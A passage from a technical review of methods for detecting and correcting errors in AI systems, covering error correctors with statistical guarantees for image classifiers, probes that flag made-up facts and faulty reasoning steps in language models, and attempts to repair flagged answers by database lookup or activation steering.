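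Results on the data used to build the planes improved steadily as the number of clusters rose from 76 to 298 (from about 19 errors per cluster to about 5), but the improvement levelled off on the held-out data. Another version added a second plane per cluster to spare correct answers that the first plane had caught by accident. It lost almost no correct answers on the data used to build it, but on new data the simpler version came to perform as well as the number of clusters grew.

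Tyukin and colleagues see overfitting in these results and suggest it may have occurred because the errors, apart from a few modest groups, were nearly perpendicular to each other. The volume calculation predicts that a plane built from a few such scattered errors will usually miss a new one. The correctors still removed a substantial share of the errors in the held-out data, so the errors were not entirely unrelated.

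### A dispatcher with several correctors

Gorban and colleagues (2021) argue that we should expect real data to form clusters. Situations differ in which things are present, so the points that represent them gather in groups instead of spreading smoothly. Training strengthens this pattern because it tends to move similar inputs together and dissimilar ones apart.

The paper proves separation theorems for such data. In the simplest one, every cluster lies in a small ball, and a plane must separate one whole ball from all the others. The radius of each excluded ball in the volume calculation grows by *R*(1 + 1/α), where *R* is the radius of the clusters. With α = 0.9 and clusters of radius 0.1 in 100 dimensions, the theorem guarantees separation from about 93,000 other clusters with 99% probability. For single points under the same conditions, the number would be about 9 × 10¹⁸, but the cluster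 theorem allows any number of points in each cluster.

The proposed "multi-corrector" has a dispatcher and a set of simple correctors. The dispatcher groups the known errors into clusters and assigns one corrector to each. It sends each new case to the corrector for the closest cluster. If that corrector flags the case as a likely error, it applies its own replacement rule. When someone reports a new error, the dispatcher updates the clusters, and only the corrector responsible for that error needs retraining.

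Gorban and colleagues tested a version of this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds, ships and trucks. They trained a network on every class except trucks. It correctly classified 84% of its training images and 73% of the test images. They took 393 activations per image from several of the network's last layers.

One task was to add trucks without retraining the network. Results improved as the number of clusters rose to about ten, but hardly improved beyond that. Building ten correctors on 20 principal components took 1.32 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for the original training on the same laptop. With 300 clusters and 300 components, performance collapsed, because splitting the data into so many clusters left only about 170 images for estimating each 300-dimensional discriminant.

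The other task was to predict the network's errors. With ten clusters and 20 components, the multi-corrector caught about 70% of the errors in the test images and wrongly flagged about 30% of the correct answers. The network made about 2,430 errors on 9,000 test images, so the multi-corrector caught about 1,700 errors and flagged nearly 2,000 correct answers. Withholding all flagged answers would raise the system's accuracy from 73% to about 86%, but it would then answer for only 59% of the images.

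This experiment did not test the design as described, because the algorithm clustered only the correctly classified images and kept all the errors in one group. It then sent each new image to the nearest cluster of correct cases, where a Fisher discriminant separated that cluster from all the errors. The result shows that distinguishing several kinds of correct case helps, but not whether the network's errors fall into groups that separate correctors could learn. The corrector also predicted only whether an answer was wrong and did not propose another of the nine labels.

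### A guarantee without high dimension

A developer can rarely check whether real data meet the conditions of the separation theorems. The 2024 conference paper by Tyukin and colleagues instead reduces each case to a single score and uses the scores of known errors to limit how many future errors the corrector will miss. The corrector can only accept or reject an answer, so its purpose is abstention.

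Each label the classifier can give has its own corrector. For the label "class 1", for example, the developer chooses a function that turns the activations into one score, which should be high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. Probes usually score in the opposite direction. The developer then collects *M* known cases where the classifier wrongly answered "class 1", chooses a share Δ, and sets a threshold so that this share of the known errors scores at or below it. The corrector rejects every new "class 1" answer that scores at or below the threshold.

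By design, the corrector catches a share Δ of the known errors. What matters is the share it will catch among new ones. The theorem states that it rejects a new error with a probability of at least

ρ(Δ, *M*) = sup over ε of (Δ − ε)(1 − 2exp(−2*M*ε²)),

where the supremum means that the developer may use whichever ε between 0 and 1 gives the highest value.

The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a result from statistics. For any threshold, the share of the *M* known errors that score below it will differ somewhat from the true probability that an error scores below it. The probability that the largest such difference over all possible thresholds exceeds ε is at most 2exp(−2*M*ε²), whatever the distribution of the scores. The bound needs to cover all thresholds at once because the developer picks the threshold after looking at the errors.

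With a probability of at least 1 − 2exp(−2*M*ε²), the known errors represent future errors to within ε. In that case, the corrector catches a new error with a probability of at least Δ − ε. The proof assumes that the corrector catches nothing in all other cases, so multiplying the two probabilities gives the bound.

In the pottery experiment described below, the corrector for class 1 had *M* = 288 known errors and Δ = 0.9167. A small ε of 0.05 gives a poor bound of 46%, because the known errors might easily be off by more than that. A large ε of 0.15 is very safe but gives away too much, and the bound is 77%. The best choice is about 0.095:

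(0.9167 − 0.095) × (1 − 2exp(−2 × 288 × 0.095²)) ≈ 0.822 × 0.989 ≈ 0.81.

The corrector should therefore accept at most about 19% of new errors with this label.

A simpler argument gives a tighter limit on the same probability. If the 288 known errors and one new error come independently from the same source, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 289 places when they are ranked by score. The threshold is the score of the 264th known error, so the new error passes only if it ranks in the top 25, which has a probability of 25/289, or 8.7%. This figure is an average over all the sets of 288 errors the developer might have collected. The inequality also shows, with 99% confidence, that the threshold from the set actually collected lets through at most about 18% of future errors.

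With Δ = 0.95, the formula guarantees that the corrector catches 90% of new errors only if the developer has about 1,450 known errors for that label. The formula does not include the number of activations.

### Sorting fragments of Roman pottery

Tyukin and colleagues tested the method on photographs of sherds, broken pieces of Roman tableware, which archaeologists sort into standard vessel forms. This is difficult because a sherd shows only part of a vessel and labelled photographs are scarce. The researchers used five forms, numbered as classes 1 to 5. They first trained an image network, InceptionV3, on 80,640 computer-generated pictures of each form. They then trained it on real photographs, including 13,994 for class 4 but only 639 for class 3.

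The network learned to answer "class 4" far too often. It gave this label to 569 of the 887 test images, although only 182 of them showed class 4. About 42% of its answers were correct.

The researchers used another 3,540 labelled photographs for the correctors. They took 512 activations per image, reduced them to 14 principal components and used Fisher discriminants as the scoring functions. The 14 components contained 99.87% of the variance, so the data were low-dimensional and the earlier separation theorems would have been of little use.

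All five correctors stayed within their bounds on the photographs used to build them. For class 1, where the bound was 19%, the corrector accepted 28 of the 288 errors, or just under 10%. With Δ = 0.9167, it should have accepted 24. The published counts for the other classes are also higher than the stated values of Δ imply, most noticeably for class 5, where the corrector accepted 18 errors instead of 10. Tyukin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

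The table groups the results on the test images by the label the network assigned. Some of the counts of correct answers and errors are calculated from rounded percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

| Label given | Answers | Correct before | Correct among accepted | Correct answers accepted | Errors accepted | Bound on errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 207 | 64% | 81% | 38 of 132 | 9 of 75 (12%) | 19% |
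| Class 2 | 31 | 48% | 69% | 11 of 15 | 5 of 16 (31%) | 43% |
| Class 3 | 28 | 57% | 65% | 13 of 16 | 7 of 12 (58%) | 39% |
| Class 4 | 569 | 30% | 47% | 15 of 173 | 17 of 396 (4%) | 9% |
| Class 5 | 52 | 71% | 74% | 31 of 37 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 46% |

Accepted answers were more reliable than the original ones for every label, though the gain for class 5 was very small. The share of "class 2" answers that were correct rose from 48% to 69%, and for "class 4" it rose from 30% to 47%. The paper instead compares the share of accepted answers that are correct, which it calls "conditional recall", with the network's recall, the share of all images of a form that the network labelled correctly. Because these two measures have different denominators, class 2 appears to improve from 8% to 69%, and class 4 appears to get worse, from 95% to 47%.

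### The price in correct answers

The corrector for class 4 met its guarantee but was of little use. In the data used to build it, the network had answered "class 4" 2,432 times, and 1,562 of these answers were wrong. The corrector let through only 61 of the errors, less than 4%, but it also rejected 688 of the 870 correct answers.

On the test images, the check accepted 15 of about 173 correct "class 4" answers and 17 errors, so most of the answers it accepted were wrong. The guarantee limits only the share of errors that pass, and there were more than twice as many errors as correct answers before the check.

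The theorem's second bound is a minimum for the share of new correct answers that the corrector will accept. It is calculated like the first, by taking the share of known correct answers that the corrector accepts and subtracting a margin for chance. For class 4, the bound is 14%, but the corrector accepted about 9% of the correct answers on the test images.

Across all five labels, the corrected system answered 157 of 887 test images and got 108 (69%) right. It rejected more than 70% of the network's correct answers. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for an abstention, as in Chow's rule, the total penalty on these images is about 514 for the original network and 49 + 730*c* for the corrected system. The correctors are therefore worth using if *c* is below about 0.64. If *c* is below about 0.31, rejecting every answer and sending all the sherds to an archaeologist gives a lower total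 still.

Tyukin and colleagues do not compare their correctors with simply rejecting answers to which the network assigns a low probability. The experiment therefore does not show how much better the activations are at identifying errors than the network's own confidence.

### Where the guarantee failed

For classes 3 and 5, the correctors accepted a larger share of new errors than the bounds allow. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of test errors, 12 for class 3 and 15 for class 5. Chance is a plausible explanation for class 3, because 7 or more of 12 errors would pass about 14% of the time if the true rate were exactly at the bound of 39%. It is less convincing for class 5, where 11 or more of 15 would pass only about 3% of the time at a true rate of 46%. Both results are even less likely if the correctors met the theorem's conditions, because they would then usually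 do better than their bounds.

The experiment also broke one of these conditions. The theorem requires the developer to choose the scoring function independently of the data used to set the threshold. Labelled photographs were scarce, so the researchers used the same ones to fit the function and set the threshold. A Fisher discriminant fitted to 45 errors in 14 dimensions partly adapts to the peculiarities of those 45. Their scores then look lower than those of new errors will be, and a threshold based on them lets too many new errors through. Tyukin and colleagues acknowledge this and chose Fisher discriminants partly because they are numerically and statistically stable, which should limit the effect. The effect should be largest for the labels with the fewest known errors, and class 5 had the fewest.

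A developer can avoid this problem by fitting the discriminant on one part of the known errors and setting the threshold on the rest. For class 5, that might have left about 22 errors for setting the threshold. Under the formula, with the same Δ, the corrector could then accept more than half of new errors.

The mix of classes had also changed, with class 3 making up 9% of the photographs used to build the correctors and 16% of the test images. The errors behind any one label come from several true classes, so changing the mix of classes changes the mix of errors. The theorem does not cover this change. A follow-up paper, *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024), provides bounds that still apply when class frequencies change. It also applies the correctors to the responses of large language models, again without retraining the models.

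## Detecting made-up facts and wrong reasoning steps in language models

The pottery classifier gave each photograph one label, which was right or wrong as a whole. A language model can write several paragraphs that mix correct dates with invented ones, so a detector has to find the specific words that are wrong, preferably while the model is still writing.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, proposed that a model's activations can show that a sentence is false even when the text sounds confident. They argued that a model needs some internal representation of truth to predict what comes next. For example, a likely continuation of "The sun orbits the Earth" is that people used to believe this. A model may still write a false sentence because it generates one token at a time without revising earlier ones. After "Pluto is the smallest", few true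 continuations remain, and GPT-4 called Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, which is false.

"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" describes a small neural network trained on a language model's activations to tell true sentences from false ones. The dataset had 6,084 sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and the network was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give about 50%. Results were weaker on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself. Activations from the best layer gave an AUC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 64%, which rose to 71% after the classification threshold was adjusted.

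### Labelling names, dates and citations

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that detect made-up entities, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations, in long answers. An entity has a clear beginning and end, so each of its tokens can be labeled. A broader claim may span a whole sentence, and fact-checking systems usually rephrase it before they verify it, which makes it hard to match the label to the original tokens.

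The researchers started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and added about ten times as many prompts of their own. The new prompts were questions about specialised topics, famous people and landmark court cases, and requests for references to research. They also instructed the models to give as many specific details as possible, which encourages errors. Five models answered the prompts, including Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

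Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then extracted the entities from the answers, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". A real person or date counted as supported only if it was also correct in its sentence. Obeso and colleagues treated entities with either of the other two labels as hallucinations, the field's term for false statements that a model presents as fact. They discarded any entity they could not match to the original answer, because Claude occasionally commented on text that wasn't there.

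### Scoring each token

The linear probe scores each token separately, using the token's activations at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and converts each score into a probability. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Averaging over all the tokens would dilute the signal when only some of them are wrong, as the last two digits might be in "born in 2002".

At the start of training, the classifier is trained to give a high score to every token inside a hallucinated entity and a low score to every other token. Training then gradually shifts to using the highest token score in each entity. By the end, the classifier needs to score only one token high in a hallucinated entity, but must score every token low in a supported one.

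A linear probe can use only information that is already linearly readable from the model's activations. Obeso and colleagues therefore also trained probes with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small sets of trainable weights to a model's layers and keeps the original weights fixed. They trained the added weights together with the probe so that the activations of hallucinated and supported entities move further apart.

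The added weights also change what the model writes. With the default settings, Llama 3.1 8B won only 34% of comparisons with its original version, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. A direct penalty on changes to the model's token probabilities largely removed this damage. At a suitable strength, the model won 53% of the comparisons and scored 71.2% on MMLU. The probe still kept most of its gain from LoRA, with an AUC on LongFact of 0.890, compared with 0.894 under the default settings and 0.854 for a linear probe.

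### Results on long and short answers

Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with three measures that use only the model's output. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Perplexity measures how improbable the chosen token was. Semantic entropy measures how widely ten sampled continuations are spread across groups, after another model has sorted them by meaning.

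The table shows the best of these three baselines in each case. HealthBench contains medical questions, TriviaQA contains short trivia questions, and MATH contains math problems. The researchers used no HealthBench or MATH examples for training.

| Test | Model | Best baseline, AUC | Linear probe, AUC | LoRA probe, AUC | LoRA probe, recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 68% |
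| LongFact | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 72% |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 68% |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 71% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 | 91% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 95% |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 69% |
| MATH | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 65% |

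On long answers, both kinds of probe far outperformed the baselines. The LoRA probes still missed about three in ten hallucinated entities at a 10% false positive rate. A 10% false positive rate means two wrong flags on average in an answer with 20 correct names, dates and citations. Asking the model whether a sentence from its own long answer contained a hallucination worked much worse than the probes, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.68.

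The baselines came closer to the probes on trivia questions, and with Llama 3.1 8B, entropy beat the linear probe. One likely reason is that a short answer consists of a single entity, so uncertainty about the next token is mostly uncertainty about the fact. In a biography, several correct names could follow "She also worked with", so entropy is high even though nothing is wrong. Semantic entropy has the same problem, because different names have different meanings.

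The choice of trivia questions also helped the baselines. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. This removed cases in which high entropy would have caused a false alarm because the model's answers varied but the one under test happened to be correct.

Short answers are easier to label, but they are a poor substitute for long ones in training. Linear probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUC on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones.

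For MATH, a solution's score was the highest score of any token in it, and its label depended on whether the final answer was correct. The linear probes transferred well to this task. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was slightly worse than semantic entropy but took less compute, since it didn't need ten extra solutions. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports gains from replacing the linear probe with a small neural network, but its AUC and accuracy figures are identical throughout, which suggests a mistake.

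### Stopping an answer when the probe fires

Obeso and colleagues also tested abstention on SimpleQA, a collection of factual questions. Their system scored each token during generation. If a score exceeded 0.5, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know".

Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With the probe, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% right. For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, a drop of 83%, and correct answers fell from about 212 to 96, a drop of 55%. Across the five models, the share of correct answers lost ranged from 46% to 71%.

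By Chow's rule, the probe reduces the total penalty for Llama 3.3 70B when the penalty for abstaining is less than about 0.80 times the penalty for a wrong answer. When it is less than about 0.50 times, answering no questions would reduce the total further. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of correct answers too large for practical use.

### Finding the first wrong step

A chain of reasoning can be wrong even when it contains no made-up facts. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) introduces GeoReason, a detector for the first wrong step. It averages the model's activations over the tokens of each step, so a ten-step solution becomes a path of ten points. The idea is that correct steps move along this path in typical ways, while the first error causes an unusual jump.

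The method first finds directions in which such jumps stand out. Let μ₀ and *C*₀ be the mean and covariance of the correct steps, and μ₁ and *C*₁ those of the first wrong steps. GeoReason computes the matrix

*M* = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + *C*₁ − α*C*₀

and keeps its 16 leading eigenvectors. In these directions, first errors lie far from the correct steps or vary widely, while the correct steps vary little. The constant α controls how strongly the method avoids directions in which correct steps vary.

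For each step, the detector combines the position on the path, the change since the previous step and the change in that change into one vector φ. Its theoretical score is the average squared distance between this vector and the vectors *Y* of correct steps,

*S* = E|φ − *Y*|².

This is the cost of transporting a single point to a cloud of points, hence the name "transport geometry". In practice, a small neural network estimates the probability of an error from these quantities and a few related ones. The first step whose estimated probability exceeds the threshold counts as the first error.

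Alvarez and Baheri call this version the teacher. It needs the true labels of a solution's steps to centre the solution's path, so it cannot check new solutions. They therefore trained a student, a recurrent network that learns from the teacher's scores and the step labels but needs only the activations when in use. The student reads the whole solution, so it works only after the model has finished.

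| Test | Teacher, AUC | Student, AUC | Linear probe, AUC | First error, student | First error, linear probe | First error, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.910 | 0.750 | 0.678 | 34.4% | 24.4% | 46.3% |
| PRM800K | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.913 | 92.9% | 68.8% | 43.8% |
| HaluEval | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.786 | 78.6% | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.900 | 96.8% | 89.3% | 68.5% |

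ProcessBench and PRM800K contain mathematical solutions with labels for each step, while HaluEval and TruthfulQA test for false statements. The student had a higher AUC than the linear probe on all four, but on ProcessBench it was worse than plain entropy at locating the first error. The AUC may also overstate how well these detectors recognize errors. Every step after the first error counts as wrong, so later steps are wrong more often, and a detector can raise its AUC by using a step's position alone.

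Alvarez and Baheri prove that their method finds the first error with high probability under stated assumptions, including that some direction in the activations encodes correctness. As evidence for this assumption, they cite the teacher's AUC, which stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 when they trained it on one model and tested it on another. But the teacher centres each path on the average of that path's own correct steps, and a step that contributes to an average lies closer to it. With three correct steps, a fourth step of the same kind would, on average, have twice their squared distance from the centre. Some of the teacher's success may therefore come from using the correctness labels to compute the centre, even if the activations contain no sign of an error.

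The proof also assumes that the first error causes a larger jump than the normal fluctuation between correct steps. False alarms accumulate with each step checked, so the guarantee weakens as the chain gets longer. On ProcessBench, even the teacher located the first error in only 68.7% of cases.

Finally, the student must preserve the gap between correct steps and errors when the model or the data change, but it did not. Students had AUCs of about 0.94 on the model they were trained on, but only 0.33 to 0.59 on other models, where chance is 0.5. On a dataset left out of training, their AUCs were 0.51 to 0.63.

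### What the labels measure

Step labels for mathematics can rely on a known solution, but Obeso and colleagues used Claude to label which entities in their long answers were false. A human annotator who checked 50 entities without seeing Claude's labels gave 84% of them the same label. The researchers also rephrased passages from Wikipedia, inserted 904 errors and had Claude label the result. Claude caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and missed the rest because it didn't extract them as entities. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities that it extracted.

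These false alarms can make up a large share of the hallucination labels. Suppose 20 of 100 extracted entities are wrong. If Claude flags all 20 and also 15.8% of the 80 correct ones, about 39% of the entities labelled as hallucinations are correct. Obeso and colleagues note that real answers may be harder to label than those in this test, because the test uses facts from Wikipedia, which are easy to verify.

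The category "Insufficient Information" adds a more systematic problem. Claude's instructions recommended it for highly specific or obscure claims it could not confirm, so a true but obscure detail could count as a hallucination. A probe may then learn to flag obscurity, and a test with the same kind of labels would count those flags as correct. The researchers repeated part of the evaluation with labels from Claude Opus 4 and found slightly higher AUCs, but a closely related model could easily have the same bias. The results on MATH are better evidence that the probes detect errors, because those labels depended on whether the final answer was correct.

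### Falsehood or uncertainty

Even with perfect labels, a probe might detect the model's uncertainty rather than a statement's falsehood. Azaria and Mitchell raised this distinction in 2023, and their examples give evidence for both possibilities. Their classifier gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a 99% probability of being true, but only 5% when the rare word "basketeer" replaced "basketball player", apparently because it confused unfamiliar wording with falsehood. Yet the classifier gave "The Earth is flat" only 3%, although the language model assigned this sentence a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates".

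Obeso and colleagues found that a probe that reads one model's activations can detect hallucinations in another model's text, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probe has no access to the activations of the model that wrote the text, so it can't be reading that model's uncertainty directly. It may be responding to facts the probed model has learned, to how familiar a claim is, or to the kind of detail that models often invent.

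Falsehoods that a model repeats with confidence are a better test of whether a probe detects falsehood or only uncertainty, since only a probe that detects falsehood should catch them. However, the model may have learned such a falsehood as if it were true, unlike a lie it tells knowingly. If its activations for the falsehood then look just like those for a true statement, no probe on that model can distinguish the two.

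Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. On the science questions they examined, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. They then tested detectors on four models and two question sets.

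| Detector | AUC on inconsistent errors | AUC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, same collection as in training | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, other collection | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy fell to about chance or below, as expected of a measure based on disagreement between samples. The probes also lost accuracy but stayed well above chance, so they detect more than variation between answers.

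Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found a similar pattern in questions that require calculations from companies' financial reports. Among answers that stayed the same in eight further samples, linear probes reached AUCs of 0.70 to 0.77 on the larger of two collections, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best single measure based on the model's output. However, a probe on a network with random weights reached an AUC of about 0.63 in a smaller trial, so superficial features of the text account for part of the result. When Wang trained the probes on one collection and tested them on the other, the AUC dropped by 0.07 to 0.16.

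Wang also tested probes that read the activations before the model started its answer. They reached an AUC between 0.70 and 0.73. Since there is no answer yet, these probes can only estimate how likely the model is to fail on the question, not whether a particular answer is false. Reading the answer as well raised the AUC by at most 0.04, so the probes probably detected mostly the risk of an error.

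A model can also repeat an answer without being confident in it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked two models the same factual questions in many wordings. About 36% of the questions the models got wrong stayed wrong in every wording, with no sign of doubt. When the researchers told the models they could answer "I don't know", this share fell to 4%, and most of the others became admissions of uncertainty. Some of the errors that probes catch in consistent answers may therefore involve uncertainty that the model doesn't express unless the prompt explicitly allows it.

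The remaining 4% are closer to firmly held falsehoods. Detectors based on uncertainty missed about half of them, though the rate varied widely between methods. The ones that use the model's internal signals were best at catching these persistent errors, and the ones that use expressions of doubt in the text were worst.

Tan and colleagues got better results by adding a second model. Different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a self-consistent error. The researchers passed each answer through the second model, trained a probe on that model's activations and combined its score with that of the original probe. This raised the AUC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. But the second model has to process every answer, so the method loses much of a probe's savings in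 computation.

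## Correcting made-up facts after they are detected

On SimpleQA, the probe of Obeso and colleagues withheld most wrong answers, but also about half of the correct ones. A system could instead try to replace flagged answers with correct ones. This lowers the error rate only if it corrects more answers than it spoils.

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, express this as a formula. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong before correction, *d* the detector's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Let *r* be the share of flagged errors that the system repairs, and *b* the share of wrongly flagged answers that it spoils. The new error rate is

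*e*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *e*)*fb*.

The first term counts errors that remain because the detector missed them or the repair failed. The second counts correct answers that the detector flagged and the repair changed to wrong ones.

For 1,000 answers with *e* = 0.2, *d* = 0.7, *r* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the detector flags 140 of the 200 wrong answers and the system repairs 70 of them, which leaves 130 wrong. The detector also flags 80 of the 800 correct answers, and the system spoils 16 of those. The total is now 146 wrong answers, so the error rate falls from 20% to 14.6%.

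If *r* = 0, the system corrects no errors, even at perfect recall, and the 16 answers it spoils would still raise the error rate to 21.6%. Correction can also add errors when the model is already accurate. If only 2% of the answers were wrong and the other rates stayed the same, the system would repair 7 answers and spoil about 20, raising the error rate to 3.3%.

### Repair with a known fact

Polat and colleagues measured these rates using database checks rather than a probe to detect errors. Their program extracts claims such as molecular formulas from a model's answer and compares them with chemical databases. If a claim is wrong, the program gives the model the database value and prompts it to answer again.

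In a test of four models on 528 prompts, the share of wrong molecular formulas fell from 22% to 4%. The program caught 82% of the errors, and the models repaired 97% of those. Without the term for spoiled answers, the error-rate formula predicts 22% × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) ≈ 4.5%.

Repair succeeded in 80% to 97% of cases for every type of claim, but the share of errors detected ranged from 19% to 94%, so detection was the bottleneck. For example, Qwen3-235B gave wrong values for 59% of formation energies, which measure the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The program caught none of the model's 57 errors during generation, so the model did not improve.

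Unlike a database check, a probe can flag a claim but cannot supply the correct value. Polat and colleagues also tested a detector with this limitation. It flagged formation energies when repeated samples from the same model disagreed. Recall rose from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate did not fall. When the model retried the flagged answers, only 46% came out correct. The detector also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values.

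Asking the models to criticise their own answers without a database made their answers about formation energies less accurate. The models corrected 35 wrong answers but changed 55 correct ones to wrong ones, which raised the error rate from 31% to 38%.

Even the database method could lower an accurate model's score. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 100% on a set of 35 physical constants before correction, and 97% and 94% after it. These drops are within the range of chance, and they disappeared once the researchers replaced an outdated reference value.

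### Steering along the probe's direction

A linear probe does provide a direction in activation space, the one in which its score rises fastest. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *v* such a direction and α the strength, steering replaces *h* with

*h* + α*v*.

Adding a vector *v*, scaled by α, to a layer's activations changes the score of a linear probe with weights *w* by exactly α(*w*·*v*). A developer can therefore always push the score at that layer below the threshold. Whether the answer improves depends on what the later layers do with the changed activations.

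In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to truthfulness. They used labelled question-answer pairs to find attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) whose activations differed between true and false answers. They then shifted those activations in the direction associated with true answers during generation. They tested this on LLaMA and two models derived from it, Alpaca and Vicuna.

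Later researchers often tested detection and correction separately, on different models. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion weights. The models answered 500 questions from TriviaQA. For each model, the researchers calculated the difference between the mean activations for correct and wrong answers. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations just before the answer began, at the layer where the probe worked best. They tried six strengths, three in each direction.

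None of the 42 combinations of model and strength turned a wrong answer into a correct one. Qwen2.5-7B had answered about 180 questions wrongly, so this result puts its *r* below about 2% at any one strength.

Roy and colleagues also compared their probes with the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer, adjusted for length.

| Model | Weights | Correct answers | Probe, AUC | Confidence, AUC |
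|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence was a better detector than the probe in every model with at least 410 million weights. The gaps for the two largest models are 0.101 and 0.081 in these results, but 0.157 and 0.087 in the paper's introduction, with no explanation for the difference. Confidence has an advantage on trivia questions, as it did in the tests by Obeso and colleagues. The probe's advantage is that it can read the activations before the model writes anything, when a system could still look the answer up, but its AUC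 at that point was only 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The steering result is narrow in scope because the models are small by current standards and the researchers changed the activations at only one position and one layer at a time. A correction rate of exactly zero is also surprising, because even random changes to a model's answers should fix a few by accident. Roy and colleagues do not report how often steering changed an answer at all, so the steering may have been too weak to matter, or strong enough to make the model write nonsense. They acknowledge that the failure could be due to poor calibration or to a direction that merely correlates with errors.

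### Why a direction can predict errors without causing them

Changing a model's activations to lower a probe's score does not necessarily correct the error. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, and holding a thermometer over a candle raises its reading without heating the room. A probe might predict errors by detecting that a question is about an obscure person, because models make more mistakes about obscure people. Making the activations look like those for a famous person would lower the probe's score, but it would not give the model the date of birth it lacks.

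Roy and colleagues also added the same vector for every question, and one vector cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions. At best, it can raise the probability of a correct answer that the model was already likely to give.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, analyse this limit mathematically. They measure how much a small steering step *v* raises the total probability of the words that express some concept. The change is approximately

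σ(*Jv*) × σ(*c*) × corr(*c*, *Jv*).

The matrix *J* describes how changes in the activations affect the model's scores for each next token. The list *c* has a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other. Both the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the step affects the output. The second, responsiveness, is close to zero if the concept's words have almost no probability to begin with. The third, alignment, measures whether the step favours those words over others. Because the factors are multiplied, steering fails if any one of them is close to zero.

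Responsiveness to steering matters most when the model lacks the fact. If steering multiplies the odds of the correct word by 2.7, a word that starts at a probability of 30% rises to 54% and becomes the most likely, but one that starts at 0.1% rises only to 0.27%.

Shafran and Geva tested the three factors on four models and 50 concepts, such as geographic locations and expressions of trust. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make the concept less likely. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. The concepts did not include whether an answer is true, so the results are only indirect evidence about correcting facts.

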